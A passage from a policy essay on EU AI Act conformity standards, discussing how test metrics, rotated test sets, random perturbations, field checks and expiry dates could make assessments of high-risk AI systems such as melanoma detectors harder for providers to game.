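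A repository also needs steady funding. Tamponi and colleagues describe the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI as a valuable but outdated foundation. A small firm that relied on an old entry could spend its testing budget on a method that authorities no longer accept.

A standard can be changed to require several metrics. Requiring both precision and recall, for example, exposes a detector that flags only the most obvious melanomas. But each added pass mark makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. If a sound detector has a 5% chance of failing each test, it has a 26% chance of failing at least one of six independent tests, and a 40% chance with ten. Some combinations of bias metrics are also impossible to meet in full. It would usually be better for the standard to require providers to report several metrics but set pass marks for only one or two.

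If test sets are undisclosed or rotated, a provider cannot train on the photographs in them, but results become somewhat less predictable. Suppose the pass mark for recall is 88% and each test set has 200 melanomas. A detector whose true recall is 90% would fail about one time in seven, depending on the set. Its provider should be able to ask for a second test, but unlimited attempts would again let detectors pass by luck. Secrecy also hides wrong labels, so an independent group would have to inspect each set, perhaps after it is retired.

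Rotating the conditions instead of the data would avoid much of this secrecy. A standard could publish twenty perturbations and have the assessor draw five at random for each assessment. A detector with filters for blur and one type of noise would then be tested on at least three perturbations that its filters do not remove. Its provider could prepare for all twenty, but doing so would bring it much closer to building a robust detector. This works only if someone other than the provider makes the draw, and the providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems.

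Field checks, which measure results in use, are the hardest to game, as the fuel meters in cars suggest, but collecting enough results takes time. A hospital that examines 10,000 people a year would see about 20 melanomas if the disease were as common as in the earlier example, too few for a precise estimate of recall. Ten such hospitals could together collect enough cases within a year, though some missed cancers would be discovered only later. An authority or a medical society would have to pool the records, since a small provider could hardly do so alone.

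In recruitment, employers could have people reassess a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing the tool's output. This would take staff time, and the results would reflect any prejudice the assessors had, but it would produce evidence about rejections that nobody now collects.

The Commission could give its citation of a standard an expiry date of, say, four years, so that a metric would lose its legal effect unless somebody defended it. At present, an old test survives until somebody manages to remove it. An expiry date would also put pressure on a committee that has already missed its deadlines. If the replacement were late, careful and careless providers alike would lose the presumption of conformity, and makers of biometric systems could suddenly need a notified body. Large companies could afford to justify their own compliance more easily than small ones.

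An expiry date makes more sense for a list of perturbations or a named benchmark than for a whole standard. The Commission could allow one short extension if a new draft had reached the enquiry stage. Carmakers resisted the scheduled correction for plug-in hybrids, which suggests that companies would lobby for further extensions. A date set when the standard is first cited, before anyone has built a product around the metric, would therefore be easier to defend than one added later.
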